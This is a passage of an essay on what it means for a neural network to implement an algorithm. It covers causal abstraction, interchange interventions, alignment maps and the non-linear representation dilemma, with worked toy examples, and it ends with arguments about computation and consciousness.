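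Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, are more optimistic that we can choose a single function in practice. They compare the problem to choosing between theories that fit the same evidence, and argue that scientists can single out a computation with the same methods they use to confirm physical hypotheses. This is plausible for the locust, because adding and multiplying lead us to expect different behaviour from the neighbouring cells. It is less plausible for wire D in the two-gate circuit, because we expect the same voltages everywhere whichever label we choose for D, so no measurement could be evidence for one label over the other.

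## Testing a proposed map by intervening on a neural network

Psychologists have to rely on timing, errors and brain injuries to find out whether a person multiplies by partial products. With an artificial neural network, researchers can read the intermediate states directly and change them. If someone claims that a certain group of units stands for the partial product 54, researchers can put those units into the state that should stand for 81 and check whether the final answer goes up by 27.

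Geiger and colleagues base an account of implementation on experiments of this kind. They use the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a more detailed one.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each that determines its value from those of other variables. The XNOR circuit is a causal model with seven variables: A1 to A4 for the input digits, B1 and B2 for the outputs of the first two gates, and C for the output of the third. The mechanism for B1 is XNOR applied to A1 and A2. We can treat other computational models the same way. The variables of a Turing machine are the squares of its tape, and those of Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata are their components.

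An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism, usually with a fixed value. B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0 on the input 1, 1, 0, 1. If we fix B2 at 1, it no longer depends on A3 and A4. The third gate now receives two 1s, so C becomes 1.

Now suppose that L is a detailed model, such as a neural network, and H is the algorithm that someone claims it carries out. H is an abstraction of L if this equation holds for every intervention i that we can translate:

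τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

"Run" gives the values of all the variables once the model has run. The map τ maps states of the network to states of the algorithm, so it serves as the interpretation function I. The map ω maps each intervention on the network to the matching intervention on the algorithm. In words, intervening on the network, letting it run and then interpreting the result gives the same answer as interpreting the intervention first and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

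This condition extends the commuting condition to interventions. Entering an input is an intervention on the input variables, so the older condition, I(g(x)) = f(I(x)), is a special case. The new condition also applies when a middle state differs from the one the input would have produced.

In the simplest kind of abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network units, and a map takes the states of that group to the variable's values. The groups can't overlap, but we can ignore units that belong to no group. If we treat the partial products 54 and 810 as separate variables, this excludes the made-to-order map that assigned them to a stored copy of "27, 32". Both groups would need the units that store the 27, because 54 depends on the 27 and the 2, while 810 depends on the 27 and the 3.

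### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues take their example from psychology. In the hierarchical equality task, someone sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs, such as two diamonds and two smiling faces, or if they differ within both pairs. It is no if only one pair matches. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not succeeded. Some psychologists have argued that the task requires a mind that works with symbols.

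The XNOR circuit is the obvious algorithm, since it checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that carries out this algorithm. It has four inputs, two rows of four hidden units, and one output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and replaces a negative total with 0, an operation called ReLU. With the weights written out, the network is:

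```
first row:    h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)        h2 = ReLU(x2 - x1)
              h3 = ReLU(x3 - x4)        h4 = ReLU(x4 - x3)

second row:   k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 - h3 - h4)
              k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 - h1 - h2)
              k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)        k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

output:       y  = ReLU(k1 + k2 - 0.99 k3 - 0.99 k4)
```

The inputs x1 to x4 stand for the digits A1 to A4. B1 is 1 if h1 and h2 are equal, and 0 otherwise. B2 depends on h3 and h4 in the same way. C is 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is positive. The second row doesn't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

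Here are two inputs worked through:

| | Input 1, 1, 0, 1 | Input 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First row (h1 to h4) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Interpreted as B1, B2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Second row (k1 to k4) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Total before the last ReLU | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 |
| Output y | 0.01 | 0 |
| Interpreted as C | 0 | 1 |

The circuit gives the same values for B1, B2 and C on both inputs.

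The last two weights have to be −0.99. If they were +0.99, two pairs that both differ would give an output of 1.98, which we would interpret as "no". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' formula for a larger version of the network also has the minus signs. Weights of exactly −1 wouldn't work either, because the output would be 0 for every input.

With the input 1, 1, 0, 1, we intervene by fixing h3 and h4 at 0, the state that stands for a matching pair. All the units in the first row are then 0, so y is 0 and C is 1. We got the same result when we fixed B2 at 1 in the circuit.

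Everything after the first row depends only on two sums, h1 + h2 and h3 + h4. Each sum is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, so there are only four combinations to check, and we have now seen three. In the fourth, where only the first pair differs, y is 0.01 again, as it should be. So the circuit is an abstraction of the network.

However, the map fails if we fix h1 and h2 both at 1. They are equal, so by the rule the first pair matches. If the second pair matches too, the circuit should give 1, but y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which counts as 0. No input produces this state, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 can't both be positive. Geiger and colleagues therefore restrict this kind of abstraction to states that the network can reach from some input. This is reasonable, but a perfect match then doesn't show how the network would behave if damage or noise pushed it into a state that no input produces.

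### Swapping states between two runs

In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand which state stands for "these two are different", so researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, called the source, and record the state of some units. Then they run it on another input, called the base, and set those units to the recorded state.

We can do this with the two runs in the table. We take 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base and 1, 0, 0, 1 as the source, and copy h1 and h2 from the source. The first row becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, so y is 0 and C is 1. In the circuit, we copy the value of B1, which is 0. B2 is already 0, so the third gate outputs 1, which agrees with the network's result.

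The number of such tests grows quickly. The larger hand-built network takes four objects, each with one of three shapes, so it has 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. There are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each middle variable. The network was built to match the algorithm on all of them, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that checks this.

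Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers use a score, the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer) ÷ (all swaps tested)

A score of 1 means they always agreed. If the right answer is "yes" half the time, guessing would score about 0.5. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes approximate abstraction as the realistic aim for large language models.

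### Looking at a layer from a different angle

So far, each variable has had its own group of units. Trained networks usually spread a variable across many units, and each unit contributes to several variables.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

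h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2
h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 if both inputs are 1, and at most 1.28 otherwise, so it is always right.

Suppose someone claims that h1 stands for the first input and h2 for the second. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy h1 from the source into the base. If the claim is right, the network should now behave as if both inputs were 1. But h1 is 0.60 in the source and h2 is 0.94 in the base, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

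The claim fails because each hidden unit mixes the two inputs. If we plot h1 against h2, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square tilted by 20 degrees. When we rotate the axes by the same angle, one new coordinate equals x1 and the other equals x2. We can swap only the coordinate for x1 and rotate back. This gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

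A rotation is an example of what Geiger and colleagues call a translation, a reversible re-description of a system's states. Because a translation is reversible, it loses no information and only changes what counts as a single variable.

Translations can be much stranger than rotations. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task. It has two inner wires: D1 shows whether the first pair matches, and D2 already carries the final answer, which the output copies. No wire shows whether the second pair matches. But if we define a new variable, B2, as the XNOR of D1 and D2, then B2 is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. Under this translation, the circuit becomes the three-gate algorithm.

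But intervening on it becomes awkward. To fix B2 at 1, we have to rewire the circuit so that D2 copies D1. To fix B1 at 0, we have to set D1 to 0 and make D2 output 1 whenever the second pair differs.

### The proposed definition of implementation

Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements a computational model if the model is an abstraction of the system after a translation from some suitable class. They call this relation "abstraction-under-translation".

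Geiger and colleagues require only that we can intervene on each variable independently, whereas Chalmers required separate physical regions, which excluded radio signals that share the same space. If we set two different variables, the order doesn't matter, and if we set the same variable twice, only the last setting counts. The two coordinates of the rotated AND network meet this condition, even though both are spread over the same two units.

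The definition relates one causal model to another, so applying it to a brain requires a causal model of that brain. It does not cover how that model relates to the brain, so Sprevak's complaint that Chalmers never explained the link between physical and abstract states still applies to that step.

Whether a network implements an algorithm also depends on which translations count as "suitable". The strange circuit with D1 and D2 implements the three-gate algorithm if every reversible translation counts, but not if only rotations do. Geiger and colleagues accept that, with no restriction on the translation, almost any network that performs a task implements almost any algorithm for it.

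### Searching for the right rotation

In a real network, a layer may have hundreds of units, and nobody can guess the right rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced a method called distributed alignment search to find it:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many dimensions of the rotated layer to assign to each middle variable.
2. Choose base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out what the answer should be after each swap.
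3. Start with some rotation of the layer. For each base and source, rotate both states, swap the dimensions assigned to the variable, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's answers move closer to the algorithm's, and repeat.

The network's weights stay fixed, so only the map changes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies this as a "what-then-where" strategy, because researchers choose the algorithm first and then search for it in the network.

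Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks with three layers on the hierarchical equality task, using random lists of numbers as the objects. The networks got every answer right, including for objects they had not met in training. The researchers then tested three claims about the middle variables. These are the best scores for the first layer:

| What the middle variables stand for | Search over groups of neurons | Neuron groups closest to the rotation | Best rotation |
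| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether each pair matches | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Which object comes first | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

No group of neurons tested came close to a perfect match, but a rotation did. The search over neurons covered only blocks of neighbouring neurons, which is presumably why it missed the grouping that scored 0.73. In the later layers, the best rotation for the two pairs scored at most 0.67, perhaps because the network had already begun to combine the two comparisons.

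A flexible search could create a match that isn't really there, and the scores in the table come from the same swaps that the researchers used to find the rotation. Testing the rotation on new swaps would be more convincing, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as using new swaps for the test. The bottom row of the table is reassuring, though, because the same search did no better than chance for the claim about which object comes first.

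The researchers also ran the search on networks with random weights, which performed the task no better than chance. The search's score stayed at chance in small networks but rose in networks whose hidden layer was far larger than the input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues take this as a check that the search can't create entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result for large networks also seems like a warning that the score can improve even when a network can't do the task.

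### When a copy of the input passes the test

A perfect score can also be misleading even when the network performs its task. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested BERT, a language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. "Taxi" implies "car", so a sentence about talking in a taxi implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication.

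The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. The best rotation in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers scored 1.00. The model seemed to have computed the relation between the two words and stored the result.

The researchers then looked for a second rotation that would divide the part of the layer assigned to the relation. They could split it almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98, into parts that represented the identities of the two words. So that part of the layer still held both words, and the model hadn't yet computed the yes-or-no relation between them. The swaps had worked because they transferred both words at once, and later layers could then compute the relation.

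The stored copy of "27, 32" passed as a finished product for the same reason, but with BERT, researchers could detect the copy by using another intervention. When they tried the same kind of split on the equality network, the score was only 0.51. That network seems to have worked out whether the first pair matched without keeping the first object's identity in that part of the layer.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They tested whether each of its twelve layers contained the separate numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. The hypothesis that a layer contained the total got a perfect score in every layer. Yet the separate numbers could still be found in the first four layers, so the model had apparently not started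 adding there. Replacing everything in a layer that affects the answer with its values from a run on another input always produces that input's answer, whether or not the model has added anything yet.

Between the early and last layers, the claims about partial sums fitted only some of the time. The sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has no access to the third when it processes the second. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the model is in different computational states for different inputs, so they combine several algorithms, each of which applies to some of the inputs. The combined description is more accurate but can be less informative, because an algorithm without middle variables fits any network that gives the right answers, and each middle variable added is another claim that could be wrong.

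### What a middle variable represents

Even if B2 matches some part of a network, we might ask why that part represents "these two faces have the same expression". Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, for example that A3 and A4 stand for two facial expressions. They then use three conditions for a middle variable to represent something:

- Information: the variable carries information about it. When the circuit runs normally, B2 is 1 exactly when the expressions match.
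- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task. The third gate needs B2 to get the right answer.
- Misrepresentation: the variable can be wrong. If both faces are smiling and we fix B2 at 0, the circuit treats them as different and gives the wrong answer.

The parts of the network that match B2 then inherit its content. In the hand-built network, h3 and h4 together represent whether the expressions match. After a rotation, the content belongs to a set of points in the layer's state space, as the philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested, rather than to particular neurons. In the circuit with D1 and D2, it is harder to say what carries the content. Geiger and colleagues suggest we have to identify it by the operations that would put the circuit into the right condition.

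The third condition causes the most trouble. In the example, B2 was wrong only because an experimenter interfered. But we also want to say that networks make mistakes on their own. Suppose a network performs the equality task almost perfectly, but one pair of different faces puts it into the state that matching faces normally produce, and it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that it misrepresents those faces as matching.

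If the network gets this case wrong, however, the three-gate algorithm doesn't fit it perfectly. Another algorithm does, with a variable that is 1 if the faces match or are that one odd pair. On the strict definition, the network implements this second algorithm, so its variable is correct for the odd pair and the network no longer counts as making a mistake. Whenever a network does something wrong, we can write an algorithm that does the same thing and fits better.

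Geiger and colleagues reply that the less accurate algorithm may explain more. It is simpler, and simpler algorithms may make better predictions. The larger system might also treat the wrong answer as an error and gradually correct it, in which case the network is moving towards the three-gate algorithm. They accept that misrepresentation then depends on our sometimes preferring an algorithm that fits the network less well.

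Cummins faced the same problem with the eight-digit calculator and left the choice of target function to whoever asks the question. The appeal to correction is more objective, because whether a system corrects its errors is a fact about the system. But it works only for systems that are still learning or receive feedback. Researchers usually freeze a network's weights before testing it, so the network isn't moving towards any algorithm.

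A perfect fit still leaves room for one kind of error. Noise or damage could switch h4 from 1 to 0 during a run, just as an experimenter might, and the hand-built network would then treat two different faces as the same. We could call this a mistake because the network normally follows the three-gate algorithm. If the network gave the wrong answer every time it saw a certain pair, we couldn't call that a mistake for the same reason, because that answer would be part of how it normally works.

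## How many maps pass the test

A rotation was enough to find the three-gate algorithm in a network trained on the equality task. If we also allow maps that stretch and rearrange a layer's states in any reversible way, we can find every other algorithm for the task too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this for a large class of networks. They call these maps alignment maps.

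### The theorem

Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under some alignment map, if five assumptions hold:

1. We could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. The network never loses information about its input, so two different inputs lead to different states in every layer.
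3. Every answer remains possible from every layer. For each answer, some state of the layer leads to it without a tie.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have a unit of its own, in the right order, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for language models. They prove that a transformer, the design behind most language models, almost certainly meets the second assumption when its weights are random, if its activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail when a language model cannot produce certain words whatever state it is in, but this seems to be rare in practice.

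The theorem does not apply to the small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, because that network loses information about its input. All four units in its first row are 0 for both the input 0, 0, 0, 0 and the input 1, 1, 1, 1.

### Why interventions don't prevent it

Suppose someone claims that a network uses partial products, when it actually works like the multiplier that only stores a copy of "27, 32" and looks up the product. Separate groups of units can't stand for 54 and 810, but an unrestricted alignment map can encode the whole problem in each of its new coordinates. For example, two coordinates can both have the value 2732, as a code for "27, 32". We can then read one as 54 and the other as 810 by calculating each partial product from the code.

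Now we try a swap, with 27 × 32 as the base and 15 × 23 as the source. The partial products of the source are 45 and 300. We copy the coordinate for the smaller partial product from the source, so the coordinates become 1523 and 2732. The algorithm's partial products would then be 45 and 810, and its answer would be 855.

No multiplication problem produces the pair (1523, 2732), so we can match it to any state of the network that leads to 855. The stored copy of "57, 15" leads there, since 57 × 15 = 855, but that state already has the coordinates (5715, 5715), and a reversible map can't give it a second pair. So we choose a state close enough to it that the network still outputs 855.

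The proof constructs a map like this for each layer in turn, and there are always enough states to use. We could list every combination that swaps can create, because we could list the inputs they come from, but the states near a suitable one form a continuous region, which contains more points than any list.

Interventions usually expose a map made after the fact, because they put the system into states that the map's maker didn't plan for. Here, however, we use the map to re-describe the layer, swap a coordinate and translate the result back, so the map determines which state we put into the network. In the example, someone had to add 45 and 810 to choose that state. The map therefore contained the addition, just as Cummins's rule for the adding machine contained multiplication, and the network only looked up 57 × 15.

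The proof relies on exact real numbers, whereas a computer stores each activation to a limited number of digits. It also gives no practical way to find the map. Experiments are needed to determine whether such maps could mislead researchers.

### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the layer as it is, so the search is over groups of neurons. Linear maps are rotations, possibly combined with reflections. Non-linear maps are small, reversible neural networks whose complexity the researchers could vary. They always tested a map on swaps they had not used to find it.

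They began with the equality task. Their network had three layers of 16 units and got over 99% of answers right. They tested the same three algorithms that Geiger, Wu and colleagues had tested.

With linear maps, the two algorithms that compare pairs again fitted the third layer much worse than the early ones. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in every layer, so the results no longer gave evidence that the comparison happens early.

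Accuracy for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50%, which is chance, whichever kind of map the researchers used. The non-linear map probably failed because it was too small. When they trained it on 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of them right, but when they trained it on 1,280,000, it never got more than 55% of them right. The network itself seemed to keep the necessary information, since no two of the 1,280,000 inputs they checked led to the same state.

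The researchers also tested networks with random weights, which can't do the task and so fall outside the theorem. The most complex maps still scored over 80% for the algorithm that compares both pairs. Simpler maps scored worse at first but improved as training progressed.

The results were more extreme for Pythia, a family of language models available at many stages of training. The task uses sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with words like "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one middle variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. If so, the algorithm outputs the second name, and otherwise it outputs the first.

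Of the four model sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size. They scored lower on the two smallest models after training, perhaps because training had bunched those models' states together, making them harder to separate.

The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly both before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers eventually scored perfectly. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

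A network that can't do a task can still get a perfect score for an algorithm that does it. The score only covers answers given after a swap, and the map determines which state goes into the network. The map can be trained to do the task itself and supply states that produce the right answers.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to use a known algorithm. The network saw three pairs of objects and had to answer "yes" if pairs 1 and 2 both matched or pairs 2 and 3 both matched. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks each of these combinations and then applies OR. The other, And-Or, checks whether pair 2 matches, checks whether pair 1 or pair 3 matches, and then applies AND.

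| Algorithm the network learned | Best linear map for And-Or-And | Best linear map for And-Or | Non-linear maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| And-Or-And | 1.00 | about 0.75 | almost perfect for both |
| And-Or | about 0.65 | 1.00 | perfect for both |

These scores are for the second layer, where the researchers had trained the network to store the middle variables. The right algorithm scored higher both times with linear maps, but the two algorithms scored equally well with non-linear maps. Non-linear maps therefore could not be used to tell which algorithm the researchers had chosen.

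### Counting the maps for a tiny network

Even without such flexible maps, many interpretations can fit one network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* used networks small enough for a large number of possible interpretations to be checked one by one. Its main example is a network that computes XOR, with two inputs, two layers of three units and one output.

They searched in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR after everything else has gone. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. For the other search, they started with algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that passed every swap. Here are the results for the main example and for another XOR network of the same size:

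| | Main example | Other network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuits that compute XOR on their own | 85 | 59 |
| Readings of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms tested with swaps | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms that passed | 2 | 4 |

Circuits in the main example had an average of 535.8 readings each. The two algorithms that passed could be located in the network in 159 ways. The researchers treated readings as the same if they differed only in which of a neuron's values counts as 1, so the free choice of labels on inner wires doesn't explain these numbers.

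One circuit in the other network had 24 readings, and the list of them shows where some of the ambiguity comes from. Two of the circuit's neurons, which we can call P and Q, each have three levels of activity:

| Inputs | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One 0 and one 1 | low | high |
| Both 0 | middle | middle |
| Both 1 | high | low |

If the middle level counts as 1 in both neurons, P shows whether the inputs match, and we can read the output neuron as reversing P. If the middle level counts as 0 in both, Q shows whether the inputs differ, and we can read the output neuron as copying Q. The same choice of boundary determines whether Shagrir's three-range gate computes AND or OR. Other readings on the list differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of values that never occur.

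Interventions can rule out some of these readings. If the output neuron only copies Q, changing P should make no difference to the answer. The swaps ruled out 52 of the 56 algorithms tested on this network, but four remained.

Larger networks had many more interpretations. As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of maps that passed the swap test rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one map that passed, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

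Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates. The more functions a network computes, the more ways we have to rule out a map, as with the calculator, where doubling every number worked for addition but failed for multiplication.

These are toy networks, and the researchers acknowledge that large language models could be different. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

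### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest reply to the theorem is to ban non-linear maps. Much research on language models already assumes that the relevant variables lie along directions in a layer's state space. Geiger and colleagues mention a reason from neuroscience, which is that if information can be extracted linearly, later parts of the system can probably use it easily. The And-Or experiment also supports the restriction, since linear maps recovered the algorithm the network had learned.

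Some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use the direction of a vector for a symbol's identity and the vector's order of magnitude for the symbol's position. They know of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, but most searches in those models assume linearity and would probably miss one. If we use only linear maps, we also can't test whether networks store information linearly.

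The restriction is also too weak to leave a single interpretation. The maps for the XOR network only grouped neurons, which is stricter than allowing rotations, and 159 of them still passed. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the variables are stored linearly. That is sensible, but it requires researchers to know something about how a network stores information before they run the test.

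### Charging for complexity

We could instead allow every map but count its complexity against it. Cummins similarly suggested that direct interpretations might be the ones with simple maps. A more recent version of the problem arose with probes, small models that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's states. A powerful probe may itself learn the property and tell us little about whether the network uses it.

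As remedies, researchers proposed checking how well the same probe could memorise arbitrary labels, reporting accuracy and complexity together, and measuring how many bits it takes to describe both the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say these proposals never settled the debate, and that the same problem has now returned with alignment maps.

It is hard to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be for a given level of accuracy. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map fits the name algorithm before training begins, while simpler maps fit it only later. Depending on how complex a map we allow, the model implements the algorithm from the start, from some point during training, or only approximately at the end. A graph of accuracy against complexity would show all of this, but not which answer is correct. It would still be more informative than a single accuracy score,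 because it would show that the trained model needs a much simpler map than the untrained one.

### Testing the map on new inputs

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a given network and algorithm, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, or that a map learned from some inputs would work on others. Sutter and colleagues compare the map in their proof to extreme overfitting, because constructing it requires complete knowledge of the network and of every state that a swap can produce.

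One test of this on the largest Pythia model used one set of names to find the map and a completely different set to evaluate it. Even complex maps now failed on the untrained model, while on the trained model the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This is a good reason to say that the trained model, but not the untrained one, uses something like the proposed algorithm.

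But the test depends on which inputs count as new. In the original experiment, the test sentences were also new, though the names in them were not, and the maps fitted the untrained models perfectly. In the equality task, the objects were random lists of numbers, so the test almost never repeated an object from the search, yet complex maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks. A new input can expose a bad map only if it changes something the map's shortcut depends on, and we may not know what the shortcut is.

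New inputs are even less helpful for the XOR networks, because XOR has only four possible inputs.

### Accepting every map that gives control

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They hold that a network does implement every algorithm we can find in it with some alignment map, because we can use such a map to control the network. For example, to make the network behave as though two faces match, we can use the map to work out what to change, then change that variable while leaving the others as they were. They treat the proof as a method for constructing such controls, at least in principle.

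However, they don't think every such map helps explain what the network does. We usually want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this with the three-gate algorithm. We would expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up or down, if the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, the middle variable stood at best for sameness among faces, not sameness in general.

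Such a prediction succeeds only if the new objects lead to the right values of the middle variables. Geiger and colleagues think this is unlikely if the map has little to do with how the system works. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's answers to altered versions of a task. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version gives the price in a different currency.

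This approach explains why new inputs matter, but the kind of control it accepts can be misleading. When a map makes an untrained model give the right names, the map may be doing most of the computation, so we have learned how to operate the model and the map together. If we call this "implementation", the word applies almost as widely as it does in Schweizer's unrestricted account. The useful distinction is then between maps that explain and maps that don't, and we still need to find out how to tell them apart.

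The approach is also less useful to someone who wants to understand a single system doing a fixed task. They could reasonably want to know whether their network was trained to use And-Or-And or And-Or, since the two networks differ even if we only care about this one task. Unrestricted maps can't distinguish them. Geiger and colleagues, however, find it hard to see what more such a person could ask for than a map that gives control.

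The paper that counted the XOR maps raises the similar possibility that if an explanation lets us predict and control a network, it may not matter that others do so equally well. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which give the same predictions. But two accounts of a network may agree on every test so far and give different predictions about what will happen after further training, and then we need to know which to trust.

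### When two interpretations are the same

Counting interpretations also requires a rule for when two count as different. Two of the four algorithms that passed for the second XOR network differ very little. One checks that the inputs are not both 1 and that at least one is 1. The other checks that the inputs are neither both 1 nor both 0. We can turn one algorithm into the other by reversing the labels on the middle variables and changing the last gate to match.

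In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if all their implementations are equivalent, meaning that we can interpret a network in one way whenever we can interpret it in the other. They use this definition to test whether two networks share an interpretation without having to specify it.

To compare networks A and B, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then check whether a variant of A has internal states more like those of another variant of A or more like those of a variant of B, and they do the same starting from B. If the networks share an interpretation, each result should occur about half the time. If p is the proportion of comparisons in which a variant is closer to its own family, the score, which they call congruity, is

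congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

It is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when every variant is closer to its own family.

The first trial used a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It compared six algorithms, four based on sorting the list and two based on counting, with 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how similar two algorithms were.

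Sun and Toneva then compared how Pythia and GPT-2 models complete a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families do this differently. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a much larger one.

They also prove limits on what such comparisons can show. If two networks' internal states are very different, their interpretations must differ too, apart from some error terms. But similar internal states are good evidence of similar interpretations only if each interpretation leaves little freedom in how a network carries it out.

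The method avoids choosing among thousands of readings, but it depends on other choices. It measures similarity by how well a linear map turns one network's states into the other's, so it relies partly on the assumption that networks store information linearly. To make variants of the language models, the researchers also had to know which parts matter for the task. They identified those parts from published circuits, but a network can have many circuits that work equally well, as the tiny XOR network did.

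Their definition of equivalence also requires us to decide first which alignment maps to allow. If we allow all of them, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. Partial products and repeated addition would then have the same implementations among those networks, so they would count as the same interpretation.

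## What the choice of map means for claims about consciousness

Cummins could let whoever asks about a calculator choose the target function. People who think that computation makes a system conscious can't leave the choice to the person asking. By consciousness they mean experience, such as what it is like to have a toothache, and a toothache hurts whether or not anyone asks about it.

The difficulty can be put as a short argument:

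1. Any system that performs the right computation is conscious.
2. Which computation a system performs depends on a map that an observer chooses.
3. So whether a system is conscious depends on an observer's choice.

Almost nobody accepts that nearly every physical system is conscious, so one of the two premises that lead to this conclusion must be rejected. Searle accepts that almost any system can be mapped onto any program, but denies that running the right program is enough for consciousness. Schweizer denies this too, though mainly because he doubts that running any one program could be enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts that running the right program is enough, but rejects the claim that almost any system runs any program, since he thinks causal and counterfactual conditions make implementation a fact about the system.

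### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind attacks the first premise. He begins with the commuting diagram, arguing that its abstract states are concepts and that concepts exist only in a mind that has formed them from experience. He says the map also exists only in such a mind, and he calls the map's owner the mapmaker.

Lerchner grants that a transistor can settle at a stable voltage by itself, but he thinks a mapmaker has to decide that a range of voltages counts as one symbol from a finite alphabet. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but nothing in the computation corresponds to it if both voltages count as the same digit.

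Lerchner infers that functionalists have the order backwards. They think physical processes give rise to computation, and computation to consciousness. In his view, certain physical processes give rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and only then can anything count as computing, so a computation can't produce the mind it depends on. Giving a computer cameras and limbs doesn't change this, he argues, because an engineer has already decided how the robot's sensors turn voltages into numbers. He doesn't restrict consciousness to living things, but he thinks an artificial system could be conscious only because of its physical constitution, not its program.

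His main example is a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. Depending on the mapping we use, we can read the series as Beethoven's Fifth, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices. The voltages themselves provide no basis for choosing among these readings.

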